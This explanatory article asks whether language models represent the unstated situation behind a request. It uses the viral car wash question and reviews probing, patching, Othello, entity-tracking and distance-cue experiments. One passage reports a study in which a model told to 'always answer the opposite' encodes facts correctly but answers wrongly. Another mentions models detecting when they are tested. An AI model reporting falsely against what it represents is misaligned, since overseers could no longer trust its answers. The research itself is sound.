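# Whether language models represent the physical situation that a request presupposes

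## What a request leaves unsaid, and what it would mean to represent it

The car wash question is a short test of practical reasoning that spread across social media in February 2026. People put it to chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on language models, neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the question to a 15 February post on the social network Mastodon from a user who goes by Kévin. In three sentences, the post expresses a wish to wash a car, gives a distance ("The car wash is 50 meters away"), and asks, "Should I walk or drive?" *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that Kévin tried Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and that all four said to walk, even though the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

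Someone who asks for directions or help with a repair describes a small part of the situation and relies on the listener to work out the rest, including which objects matter, where they are, and what the goal requires. Whether a language model does this is a separate question from whether its answer depends on the details it worked out. An answer of "walk" is not enough to settle either question.

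### The parts of the question

Very little of what a person needs in order to answer correctly is in the three sentences.

| Part | In the car wash question | Stated, or left to the reader? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A clean car | Stated |
| Place for reaching the goal | The car wash | Left to the reader; the post gives only its distance |
| Object | The car | Stated |
| Object's location | At home, near the person asking | Left to the reader |
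| Precondition | The car must be at the car wash | Left to the reader |
| Available actions | Walking or driving | Stated, but not what each does to the car |
| Salient cue | 50 metres | Stated |

A *precondition* is something that must be true before an action can achieve its goal. A *hidden constraint* is a condition that the goal requires but the request never states. A *presence constraint* is a hidden constraint that some object must be at the destination. A *salient cue* is a stated detail that suggests an answer by itself, as a short distance suggests walking.

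The car is at home and has to be at the car wash, and of the two actions on offer, only driving moves it. Driving is therefore right whether the distance is 50 metres or 5 kilometres. Distance matters only when the car may stay where it is. Li, Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who goes to the car wash to buy a gift card. The destination and the choice of actions are the same, but the new goal removes the hidden constraint that the car must be there, so walking is now the sensible choice. A model that had merely learned to answer "drive" whenever a car wash comes up would get the original question right but the gift card question wrong.

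Models get the original question wrong in different ways. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* collected written reasons along with the answers. The usual reason for walking was that 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel, which ignores the purpose of the trip. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. This answer recognises that the car has to be at the wash, but walking would leave it behind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if an automatic wash needed the car, but still chose walking. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an answer from the Chinese model DeepSeek in which the only reason to drive is difficulty with walking. These explanations can't be taken as records of how the models reached their answers, because a network can produce a plausible reason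 that had no part in its choice.

IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes people on social media who blamed the testers for leaving out information. They have a point, since nothing in the post rules out a car that is already at the car wash, or a person who only wants to fetch a bottle of shampoo. Asking "walk or drive?" also implies that both are real options, and a listener could take that as a hint that the car need not come along. When Rapidata put the same forced choice to 10,000 people for Wunderlich's test, 71.5% chose driving and the rest chose walking.

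Still, the ambiguity doesn't fully excuse a confident recommendation to walk. A listener who found the request unclear could ask where the car is, or answer "drive, unless the car is already there". But an assistant can't ask about everything. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, told the company's magazine that constant questions would soon annoy users. In practice, an assistant has to assume the most likely situation, and somebody who wants to wash a car and is wondering how to get to the car wash most likely has the car at home.

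### Presupposition, common ground and situation models

In the strict linguistic sense, a *presupposition* is something a speaker takes for granted by choosing certain words. Someone who says "my car" presupposes having a car, and negation doesn't change this: "I don't want to wash my car" still presupposes one. The car's location is not a presupposition in this sense, since no word in the post conveys it. In a looser, everyday sense, a request presupposes whatever has to hold for it to make sense, and that includes the car's location.

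The reader infers the car's location from *common ground*, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's term for what everyone in a conversation takes for granted and knows the others take for granted too. The common ground here includes the facts that cars stay where people leave them, that most people leave them at home, and that a car wash cleans only the cars that customers bring. The person asking relies on all of this and would find it odd to say any of it.

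A reader combines the words of a text with the common ground to build a *situation model*, a representation of the objects, places, goals and events that the text is about. The term comes from Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch, whose *Strategies of Discourse Comprehension* (1983) distinguished three things a reader may retain: the exact words, the statements those words express, and the situation they describe.

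Earlier memory experiments had already given a reason to separate them. In 1972 John Bransford, Richard Barclay and Jeffrey Franks had people listen to a sentence about three turtles resting on a floating log while a fish swam beneath them. Many listeners later believed they had heard that the fish swam beneath the log. Those words were not in the sentence, but they were true of the scene it described. Listeners made this mistake less often when the turtles rested beside the log, where a fish could swim beneath them without passing under the log. An experiment by Arthur Glenberg, Marion Meyer and Karen Lindem (1987) is closer to the car wash example. Their participants read about a character who either put on a sweatshirt or took it off before going for a run. A little later, they recognised the word "sweatshirt" faster if the runner was still wearing it. Both versions of the story had mentioned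 the sweatshirt, so the difference came from readers keeping track of where it was.

A reader who treats the car wash question the same way builds a scene with the car at home, and can notice that walking would leave it there. Psychologists have to infer such scenes from memory errors and reaction times. Researchers can inspect the numbers inside a language model directly, but they first need to decide what would count as finding a scene there.

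### World models and "situational awareness"

Researchers usually call what they look for a *world model*, a term with a weaker and a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, it is an internal representation of the state of the world behind the input. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) adopts this sense and illustrates it with a robot vacuum cleaner, in which a network receives camera images and controls the motors. The network contains a world model if a simple function can read the robot's position on a floor plan from the network's internal state. It uses that model if the motor commands can be computed from the position on the plan. Containing a world model and using it are separate findings, and much of the dispute over the car wash depends on the difference.

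Good performance alone doesn't establish either. The same three researchers point out that a programmer could write a table listing the next board for every sequence of moves in tic-tac-toe. A program that used this table would never make an error, but it would be unhelpful to say it had a model of the game.

In the stronger sense, a world model also predicts the effects of actions. The term has this meaning in the branch of reinforcement learning (training by reward) where a program plans by trying out moves on an internal model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg leave this sense to later work. For the car wash, a world model in the weaker sense would encode that the car is at home. One in the stronger sense would also encode that driving would move the car and walking would not. Answering the question seems to require the stronger kind, or a learned shortcut that gives the same result. A network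 could represent the car's location perfectly and still give the wrong advice because it doesn't work out what walking would change.

In AI safety, "situational awareness" usually means a model's knowledge of itself and its own circumstances, such as that it is a language model, who trained it, and whether it is being tested or talking to a real user. The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Rudolf Laine and colleagues published in 2024, tests for this knowledge, for instance by checking whether a model can recognise text that it wrote itself. The car wash question concerns a grasp of the *user's* physical situation. This is closer to the older use of the phrase in research on pilots, where it means noticing what is around the aircraft, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A model might have one ability without the other. For example, it might work out that somebody is testing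 it with a trick question and still tell them to walk to the car wash.

### Looking inside a language model

A language model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*, several dozen in a typical model. Each layer updates every token's vector, partly by using information from earlier tokens. The vector for one token at one layer is a *hidden state*. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token that could come next, including "walk" and "drive".

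In these models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the hidden states at "car" in the first sentence cannot reflect the 50 metres mentioned in the second. If the network represents the whole situation anywhere, it must do so towards the end of the question, which is why researchers often examine the final token.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that learns to read a property from a model's hidden states. For the car wash, a researcher would collect the final hidden states from many questions in which the car must come along and many in which it need not, train the classifier to tell them apart, and test it on new questions. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) used this method in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*. They wrote 100 everyday scenarios, each with the constraint present in one version and removed in another, and fitted a separate probe at every layer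 of two models. They kept all versions of a scenario together in either the training set or the test set, so that the probe could not succeed by memorising scenarios.

A successful probe shows that the information can be extracted, but not that the rest of the network uses it. The two versions of a scenario also differ in wording, so the probe may be detecting the wording instead of the situation.

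*Activation patching* tests whether a hidden state influences a model's output by copying that state from one run into another. For the car wash, a researcher would run the model on a version that says outright that the car must be at the car wash, then copy the final token's hidden state at one layer into the corresponding place in a run on the original question, and see whether the answer changes from "walk" to "drive". Li, Krishnan and Padman patched in this way and measured the change in the gap between the log-probabilities of the correct answer and the tempting one. They also patched the same states into runs on constraint-removed questions, where the answer should not change. Without that check, a patch that pushes every answer towards "drive" would look like a success. Even with it, the patch may have carried over the conclusion along with the constraint, or instead of it, because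 a hidden state holds many things at once and in later layers may already contain information that favours one answer.

*Steering* is more selective. The researcher finds a direction in the space of hidden states that is associated with some property, then adds or scales it while the model runs. For the car wash, one could average the hidden states over questions in which the car must come along and subtract the average over questions in which it need not. One could then add the difference during a run on the original question and see whether "drive" becomes more likely. The strength is adjustable, so a researcher can also look for a setting that corrects the car wash answer without changing the gift card answer.

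All three methods need access to a model's internals. Outside researchers have that access only when a developer releases the model's weights, the learned numbers that define the network. ChatGPT and Claude, two of the assistants in the original post, don't have public weights, so outsiders have to judge them by their answers.

### Four views

Researchers and commentators explain the answer "walk" in four main ways, and some of them combine more than one.

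- Language models build a model of the situation behind a text, because predicting text well requires one, and the car wash is a lapse in an ability that they have.
- Language models answer from surface cues, so that a short distance brings out "walk" and the purpose of the trip shifts the answer only a little.
- The hidden constraint is present in the model's hidden states, but it fails to reach the decision.
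- The trouble begins with the training text, because people seldom write down what everyone already knows, such as that a car has to be at the car wash before anyone can wash it there.

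## The case that language models build a model of the situation

People who hold that language models build a situation model usually start from the training task, which is to predict the text that comes next. Suppose a story describes a chest that contains nothing but an old key, and continues, "You pick up the key." The next sentence can't have you taking an apple out of the chest, because the chest is now empty, although no sentence says so. Li, Nye and Andreas use an example like this in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) to argue that what can come next depends on the situation as well as the wording. A system that tracks the chest's contents can rule out the apple, while one that has learned only which words tend to follow which would need to have been trained on a very similar story.

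In CBMM's *Language Models as World Models*, a recorded MIT lecture, the speaker describes the rival possibility as "just a really good model of the surface statistics in text". People who favour situation models don't deny that language models use such statistics. Li, Nye and Andreas argue only that prediction depends in part on representations of the situation, which they call approximate and prone to error. On this view, answering "walk" is like the lapse of a person who knows where the car is but still sets off on foot.

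### Why training might produce a situation model

If tracking the situation helps a model predict text, then helping it track the situation should improve its predictions. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) reports a test of this on Alchemy, a collection of instructions for pouring, mixing and draining coloured liquids in beakers. Adding descriptions of the beakers' contents to the training text improved both the model's predictions of the instructions and its ability to report the contents. This supports the premise that tracking helps prediction, but it also suggests that ordinary training had not given the model a full record of the beakers, since a model with such a record should have gained little from the extra descriptions.

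Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, give a mathematical version of the argument. They assume that *d* hidden yes-or-no variables produce the data that a network sees, and that training favours simple solutions. Their measure of complexity is *degree*. One can write any function of yes-or-no inputs as a polynomial, and its degree is the largest number of inputs multiplied together in a single term. A network can solve each task with its own formula, straight from the data, or it can first recover the hidden variables and then reuse them. For one task the direct formula is never the more complex of the two, so nothing pushes the network towards the hidden variables. With *n* tasks the cost of recovering them is spread out, and the reusable solution is simpler whenever

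deg(h₁ | Φ) + … + deg(hₙ | Φ) > d²

Each term on the left is the amount by which having the recovered variables, Φ, lowers the degree of one task.

Predicting the next word across a huge range of texts seems to involve a very large number of tasks, so the result supports the view that language models build a model of the situation. However, the proof assumes that the data completely determine the hidden variables, and a request doesn't completely determine the situation behind it. Someone whose car is at home and someone whose car is already at the car wash could write the same three-sentence request.

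### What would count as finding one

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define a world model by conditions that an experimenter can check. The definition starts with a world and an *observation function*, which turns the world into the network's input. For the car wash, the observation function is the act of writing the post, which leaves out most of the world. They then cut the network in two at a hidden layer. The first part computes the hidden layer from the input, and the second computes the output from that layer.

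| Piece of the definition | In the car wash question |
|---|---|
| World, W | The person, the car in the driveway, the car wash 50 metres away |
| Observation function, α | Writing the post |
| Input, X | The three sentences |
| First part of the network, f₁ | The layers up to the one under study |
| Hidden layer, Z | The hidden states at that layer |
| Readout, g | A linear probe |
| World model, M | The car's location |
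| Second part of the network, f₂ | The remaining layers |
| Output, Y | Probabilities for "walk", "drive" and every other token |

The hidden layer contains a world model if two routes to the same description agree. One route describes the world directly, by a function φ. The other observes the world, runs the first part of the network and reads the description from the hidden layer:

φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

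Both φ and g must belong to classes of simple functions that the researcher fixes beforehand. Usually g is linear and φ is something a person can easily judge, such as where a car is. Without this restriction, almost any model would meet the definition, because a complicated enough g could work out the car's location by itself.

Three further conditions rule out other cases where a probe succeeds without showing that the network has a world model. One is that the world model must be *learned*, which requires that no equally simple function can read it straight from the input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map of geography, so finding such a map in a network may show nothing about what the network computed. Similarly, if every question with the car at the wash includes the words "already there", a classifier that checks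 for those words will do as well as any probe.

A world model is *emergent* if no simple function can recover it from the output. The car's present location can meet this definition, but the requirement that the car be at the car wash may not, because the answer "drive" nearly reveals it.

To be *causal*, the world model must predictably affect some aspect of the output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's example is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained on Amazon reviews in 2017. One of its units tracked whether a review was favourable, and fixing that unit at zero or one made the network write negative or positive reviews. In the car-wash example, the relevant output is the choice between walking and driving. Changing the car's encoded location from home to the car wash should remove the reason to drive.

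The definition is hard to apply to an unstated location, because the post reads the same wherever the car is. The hidden layer is therefore the same too, and no readout can recover the car's true location in every case. At most, a network can fill in the usual location, as a human reader does. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg allow for *local* world models, which hold only in part of the world, and expect nothing more from general-purpose systems. But if researchers consider only people whose cars are at home, a readout that always outputs "home" succeeds without using anything from the network. They need requests whose wording changes the likely location without stating it. For example, someone who wants to *collect* a car from a car wash 50 metres away has presumably left it there, and should walk.

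### Beakers and chests

Li, Nye and Andreas looked for this kind of record in two early language models, BART and T5. They fine-tuned the models on the Alchemy instructions and on transcripts from TextWorld, which generates text-adventure games with rooms, containers and objects. They then froze the models and trained linear probes to read facts such as "the chest is empty" from the hidden states at the words naming each object.

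On TextWorld, the T5 probe got every fact right for 96.9% of objects and pairs of objects, and the complete state right in 53.8% of cases. On Alchemy, it was right about 75.5% of beakers, modestly better than the 62.7% expected from assuming that nothing had changed since the start. It got all the beakers right at once only 14.3% of the time. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) reports that Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster later traced most of the 2021 accuracy to trivial cases.

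Intervening on a model's hidden states gives better evidence. Li, Nye and Andreas wrote pairs of texts that began with the same beakers. One text ended by draining the first beaker and the other by draining the second. They took the hidden states from one text and replaced those for the second beaker with the corresponding states from the other, so that the mixture in effect described both beakers as empty, which neither text did. Of the instructions that T5 then generated, 75.4% were possible with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unmixed originals. The rest of the network must therefore use the information about the beakers in these states.

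### The Othello board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small eight-layer network on transcripts of Othello games instead of natural language. Othello players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any opposing discs they trap between their own. Each transcript was only a list of squares, and the network was given neither the board nor the rules. Yet after training on 20 million randomly generated games, its top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorization can't explain this, because when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, the retrained network still made errors on only 0.02% of test moves.

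They then tried to read the board from the hidden states. A two-layer probe misjudged as few as 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% in an untrained network. Linear probes never got below 20%, so anyone who accepts only linear readouts could still have doubted the finding. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) describes how Neel Nanda and colleagues resolved this in 2023. They used linear probes to test whether each disc belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white, and got error rates under 10%. The network had encoded the board in terms the first researchers hadn't thought to test. Similarly, a failed probe for "the car is at home" wouldn't show that a network doesn't represent where the car is, since it might instead encode that the car is with the person asking.

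Li, Hopkins and colleagues also adjusted the hidden states until their probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then checked which moves the network predicted as legal. The predictions changed to match the altered board, so the representation met the causal condition as well.

Yuan and Søgaard repeated the Othello training with seven language models. They looked for a linear map that would align one model's hidden states with another's, without using probes, and found close agreement, with up to 99% accuracy even when they supplied no matched pairs. This answers the worry that a probe might have learned the board by itself, but networks trained on the same games could also have learned the same shortcuts. The models did worse when they had to produce two moves in a row instead of one. Error rates rose from below 0.1% to between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models were trained on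 all the synthetic games, and from 3.3–13.7% to 21.9–37.2% when they were trained on human championship games.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept that the original Othello network also relied on brittle rules of thumb. Good prediction doesn't guarantee a good model either, since networks trained on city routes have predicted almost perfectly with incoherent internal maps. Othello is also an unusually favourable case, because which moves are legal depends directly on the board. The list of moves determines the whole board, whereas a request determines much less of the situation.

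### People, jobs and a carried football

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) asked whether a model keeps track of which facts belong together in ordinary language. Their texts described two people, each with a country, a job and a favourite food. To keep track of these facts, a model must encode that Greg is the nurse, not just that the text mentions Greg, Laura, a nurse and a physicist.

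The researchers trained simple probes to detect names, countries, jobs and foods at each word. They then looked for the part of the hidden state that links a person to an attribute, by erasing the links and searching for the directions in which a small change would restore them. Fifty dimensions out of 5,120 were enough, and swapping two people's values in those dimensions made the model swap their attributes. A *propositional probe* uses both steps: it finds the names and attributes, matches each attribute to the name with the strongest link, and lists the resulting facts.

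Feng and colleagues built the probe with stock sentences and then tried it on short stories and Spanish translations, using Tulu-2-13B, a model with 13 billion weights. A score of 1 means that the probe's list matches the true list perfectly, and 0 means that they share nothing. The probe averaged 0.99 on stock sentences, 0.90 on stories and 0.78 on the translations. Asking the model direct questions gave 1.00, 0.98 and 0.78. When they put "Always answer the opposite" before the stock sentences, the score from direct questions fell to 0.49, but the probe's stayed at 0.99. So a model can encode the situation correctly while giving wrong answers about it. The same could happen with the car wash, although these texts stated every fact explicitly.

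Drożdż and Heilbron used models' behaviour to test whether they track where objects are. They wrote short stories about someone tidying a room, moving things like keys and postcards between a box, a bag, a drawer and a basket. Models had to give a higher probability to a continuation where the object was taken from the right place than to one where it was taken from the wrong place. Human readers chose between the same kinds of continuation under time limits, and were right 79.3% of the time. In the Pythia family of open models, accuracy rose from 53.5% with 70 million weights to 89.6% with 12 billion, and reached the human level at 410 million. Earlier studies, using plainer lists of boxes and their contents, had found reliable tracking only in models with at least 7 billion weights and heavy training on computer code.

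To check that the models weren't guessing from familiar pairings, such as keys and drawers, Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the objects with made-up words or with absurd choices such as a volcano. Accuracy changed by less than three percentage points. This rules out guesses based on the objects, but not every shortcut. In the sample stories they print, the object is always in the last place named for it, so a model could answer correctly by giving that place, without representing the room.

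Such a rule fails on some stories. If Mary picks up a football and walks into the garden, the football is in the garden, although the sentence about walking doesn't mention the football. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, tried to recover every object's location after every sentence of such stories. The most successful decoders first predicted where each person was and who held each object. A fixed rule then placed each carried object with its holder and left every other object where it was. One of these decoders, reading the hidden states of the 7-billion-weight model Qwen2.5, located objects correctly 98.1% of the time. A linear probe that predicted the objects' locations directly was correct 42.0% of the time.

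The high figure is weak evidence about the language model. Liu ran the same decoder on the vectors for the words of each sentence, before the language model had processed them, and it scored 98.5%. The decoder itself stored information from earlier sentences and applied the rule about carrying. This state therefore fails Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's condition of being learned, since a decoder of the same kind can get it from the input. The 42.0% figure better shows what a simple readout can find, and it suggests that the football's location isn't readily available at the end of each sentence.

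### When the model works out the state

One explanation is that language models work out much of the situation only when a question requires it. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models a description of seven boxes and their contents, followed by instructions to put objects in, remove them or move them, and then the words "Box 1 contains the". They trained probes on the hidden state at the final "the". Probes for which box held any mentioned object stayed below 30% accuracy in CodeLlama-13B (chance was about 12%). Probes for whether an object was in the queried box came close to 90% (chance was about 50%).

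These results count against the view that a model updates a complete scene as it reads. Tang and colleagues also did not find the box's earlier contents in earlier layers and its later contents in later ones, as they would have if the model replayed the events in order. The model seemed to gather the relevant information all at once, when it reached the question.

The method of gathering had a flaw. When an instruction removed an object, the model attached a kind of "removed" mark to the object without tying it to a particular box. This worked in the original test because each object appeared in only one box. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail if a text said to remove the hat from Box 0 when the hat was in Box 3. That instruction should have no effect, but CodeLlama-13B wrongly removed the hat from Box 3 in 84% of such cases, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. Erasing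 the mark inside CodeLlama-13B brought the object back in 66% of the failures. The mark therefore influences the answer, but it doesn't reliably track where each object is.

Still, a situation model doesn't have to cover everything. Li, Cao and Cheung distinguish a general description of the world, which would help predict whatever comes next, from one that keeps only what matters for a goal. Human readers don't work out the location of everything in a story either. In the car wash case, it would be enough for a language model to represent the car's location when choosing between walking and driving.

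### From Dallas to Austin by way of Texas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) has the clearest example of a model using something the text doesn't mention. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". A person would reach that answer by thinking of Texas, which the sentence never names. The model might do something similar, or it might have memorised a direct connection between Dallas and Austin.

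To find out, the researchers built a second network that imitates parts of the first but is easier to interpret. It has 30 million *features*, units that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or the idea of a capital. For a given prompt, they could trace which features strengthened which others and draw the result as a graph, with related features grouped together. In the graph, the Dallas features activated Texas features, and these combined with the features for "capital" to make the word "Austin" more likely. A more direct route operated alongside this two-step one.

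Because the graph describes an imitation of Claude, the researchers tested its predictions in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features for naming a capital changed little, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

The researchers then ran a matching sentence about Oakland, which is in California, and noted which features represented California. When they ran the Dallas sentence again with the Texas features suppressed and the California features activated, the model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. Its answer therefore depended on its representation of the state, which the sentence never named.

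This is strong evidence for the causal condition but weaker evidence for the other two, because a simple table of cities could supply "Texas" from the word "Dallas", and the answer "Austin" also identifies the state. The example was also chosen from the cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they present their cases as proof that such mechanisms exist, not as a measure of how common they are.

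### How far this carries over to the car

We can infer that the chest is empty and the football is in the garden from events that the text reports. Dallas being in Texas is a fixed fact, written down in many places. But the car being at home is a reasonable assumption that could be false on any particular day. To represent it, a model has to supply something that the text doesn't entail and that no reference book could confirm.

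A result from Feng and colleagues suggests that general expectations affect how models represent a situation. The researchers wrote texts that stated the sex of two people with different jobs, sometimes against the stereotype. The model's answers leaned towards the stereotype, and so, to a lesser extent, did the links between person and attribute that they read from its hidden states. If expectations can distort a stated fact, they might also fill in an unstated one. For example, a model might represent a car as being at home because cars usually are. But the experiment didn't test texts that left the relevant fact unstated.

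The wording of the question matters too. "The state containing Dallas" specifies the kind of thing to look for, and "Box 1 contains the" names the box, but "Should I walk or drive?" doesn't mention the car's location. A model that gathers only what this last sentence calls for might collect just the distance. If it instead gathers whatever bears on the goal, it would have reason to include the car, since the post opens with the wish to wash it.

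Choosing well also requires a world model in the stronger sense, one that predicts what each option would do to the car. The tracking studies cover moves that have already happened. They give good reason to expect that a model told "I drove to the car wash" would place the car there, and that one told "I walked" could leave it at home. But the person asking has done neither yet, so answering well requires comparing two possible moves before either happens. Apart from the harder two-move test in Othello, these experiments barely test this.

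## The case that language models answer from surface cues

On this view, a language model can answer the car wash question without representing that the car is at home or that walking would leave it there. Each prominent phrase makes some answers more likely and others less likely, these effects add up, and the model gives the answer with the highest total. "50 meters" strongly favors "walk", because people writing about short distances usually describe walking them. "Wash my car" favors "drive", because texts about cars often mention driving, but its effect is weaker.

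A model that answers from surface cues would give good advice most of the time, since most people who are going 50 metres should walk. Ordinary questions therefore can't show whether a model relies on cues or represents the situation. The two views predict different answers when a cue conflicts with the situation. A model that represents the need to bring the car should ignore the distance, while one that adds up cues should respond to distance in much the same way whatever the trip is for.

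### Moving the car wash further away

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested this on seven open-weight models, five from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. They asked the car wash question with 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same with a question about going out for coffee, where the choice between walking and driving reasonably depends on distance.

The researchers didn't let the models write out an answer. They began each reply with "Final:" and measured the probability that each answer word would come next. Their score is the *log-odds* of walking:

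s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A score of zero means that walking and driving are equally likely answers. Positive scores favour walking, and each increase of about 0.7 doubles the odds of walking over driving. The researchers averaged the scores for five phrasings at each distance.

If a model applied the hidden constraint, its car wash scores should stay below zero and hardly change with distance. If it went by distance alone, its car wash and coffee scores should be the same. The results fell in between. For each model, the car wash curve was roughly the coffee curve moved towards driving by some amount *c*:

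s_wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) − c

| Model | Coffee, 10 m | Car wash, 10 m | Average shift | Correlation of the curves (r) | Distance at which car wash answer first becomes "drive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 0.97 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 0.97 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 0.80 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 0.96 | 2 km |
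| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 0.96 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 0.94 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 0.92 | 10 m |

Qwen3-8B, for example, switched from recommending walking to recommending driving at 200 metres for the car wash and at 1 kilometre for coffee. The goal of washing the car made it more likely to recommend driving, but it still favoured walking when the car wash was close. The curves relating distance to this choice also had similar shapes when the researchers replaced the car wash with a petrol station or a tyre shop, with correlations of at least 0.80 for every model.

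The formula is only approximate. A correlation measures whether two curves rise and fall together, so it can be high even if one is much flatter than the other. In five of the seven models, the curves were further apart at 10 metres than on average. The goal therefore had somewhat more effect at the shortest distance, where it was most needed, but in six models it still wasn't enough.

### A right answer from a weak preference

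With the car wash 100 metres away, GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving on all six phrasings of the question, while the other six models preferred walking on all of them. Judged by accuracy alone, only GPT-OSS-120B would seem to have understood that the car must be at the car wash.

The coffee scores suggest another explanation, which is that GPT-OSS-120B had only a weak preference for walking to begin with. Even for coffee 10 metres away, its score was only +0.9, or odds of about 2.5 to 1. Its average shift of −2.5 would take that to −1.6, which favours driving. The measured score was −2.1 because the shift at 10 metres was a little larger than average. The goal shifted Qwen3.5-27B's score by almost the same amount, −2.4 on average, but that model started from +6.1 and so still favoured walking.

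Qwen3-4B had the largest shift but was also the most confident that one should walk to the car wash. A model's answer can therefore depend more on how strongly it favours walking short distances than on how much the goal affects it. The large shift doesn't mean that Qwen3-4B represented the goal best, since its scores were more extreme in general.

GPT-OSS-120B did worse on the tyre shop question, where someone with a flat tyre needs a new one. The average shift was only −0.5, and the model still slightly favoured walking at 10 metres. However, driving may not be the right answer here, since Li, Zhang and colleagues' own benchmark uses driving on a flat tyre as an example of an option that won't work.

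Adding up cues can also give the right answer every time. In two further tests on six of the models, the researchers varied the distance someone would have to carry a large purchase and the price at a cheaper business that didn't offer the service needed. The curves for these questions were again correlated with those for comparable questions without a constraint, but the shift was large enough that four of the six models never recommended carrying the purchase and five never recommended the cheaper business. The surface-cue view can therefore account for successes as well as failures, which makes it harder to refute unless its supporters say in advance how much each cue should count.

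### How much more distance matters than the goal

The often-quoted figure that distance has between 8.7 and 38 times as much influence as the goal comes from an earlier version of a paper by Li, Zhang and colleagues. In the revised version, they treat such ratios only as a rough ranking.

They obtained the ratios by *occlusion*, changing one part of a question and measuring how much the score changes. They replaced the phrase for the goal or the distance with a blank, made it vaguer, or reversed what it implied. For example, they replaced washing the car with "buy a coffee", and 100 metres with 100 kilometres. They then divided the average effect of changing the distance by the average effect of changing the goal.

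| Change | Lowest ratio among the seven models | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 1.3 | 37.1 |
| Vaguer wording | 0.5 | 18.7 |
| Reversed meaning | 4.2 | 38.2 |

The main problem is that the changes to the two phrases aren't comparable. Multiplying a distance by a thousand is an extreme change, and nobody can say what an equally extreme change of goal would be. The vague wording for the distance, "not far from my home", still suggests a short walk, whereas "take care of something" removes the goal almost entirely. The ratio is also unstable when a model hardly responds to the goal, because the goal's effect is the divisor and, when it is close to zero, a small change in it can make the ratio much larger or smaller.

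Distance usually had a larger effect than the goal, but how much larger varied. The range from 8.7 to 38 matches the results for reversed meanings in the six models other than GPT-OSS-120B. With vaguer wording, GPT-OSS-120B responded about twice as much to the goal as to the distance.

### Inside a walk-or-drive decision

*Playing around with circuit tracing*, one person's exploratory study, looked for the source of the distance effect inside Qwen3-14B. It used the same kind of feature graph as Anthropic's study of Dallas and Austin. The prompt asked only whether to walk or drive to "my destination", with no car wash or hidden constraint. The model switched from recommending walking to recommending driving at about 6,000 metres.

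The author compared graphs for 3,000, 6,000 and 9,000 metres and examined the features that appeared in all three. Earlier layers had features for units, then for particular distances and for travelling a distance. At the point where the model had to answer, it had features for broad topics such as public transport and car dependence. Features for the words "walk" and "drive" came last. The author found few features that seemed to represent a distance as walkable or to compare walking with driving.

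The broad features did affect the answer. Strengthening the public transport features pushed the model towards walking at every distance, even though the prompt didn't mention public transport. Strengthening the car dependence features pushed it towards driving. Both groups of features shifted the choice between cycling and driving in the same way, but had little consistent effect on the choice between walking and cycling. They therefore seem to encode something like a general attitude to driving.

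This is consistent with the answer coming from associations between topics, but the study gives that idea only limited support. The author kept only the features common to all three graphs, which was likely to select broad features and miss any that responded to a particular range of distances. The graphs also included influences that the method couldn't identify. Because the prompt gave no purpose for the trip, the model had no particular situation to represent.

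### Sums and lengths

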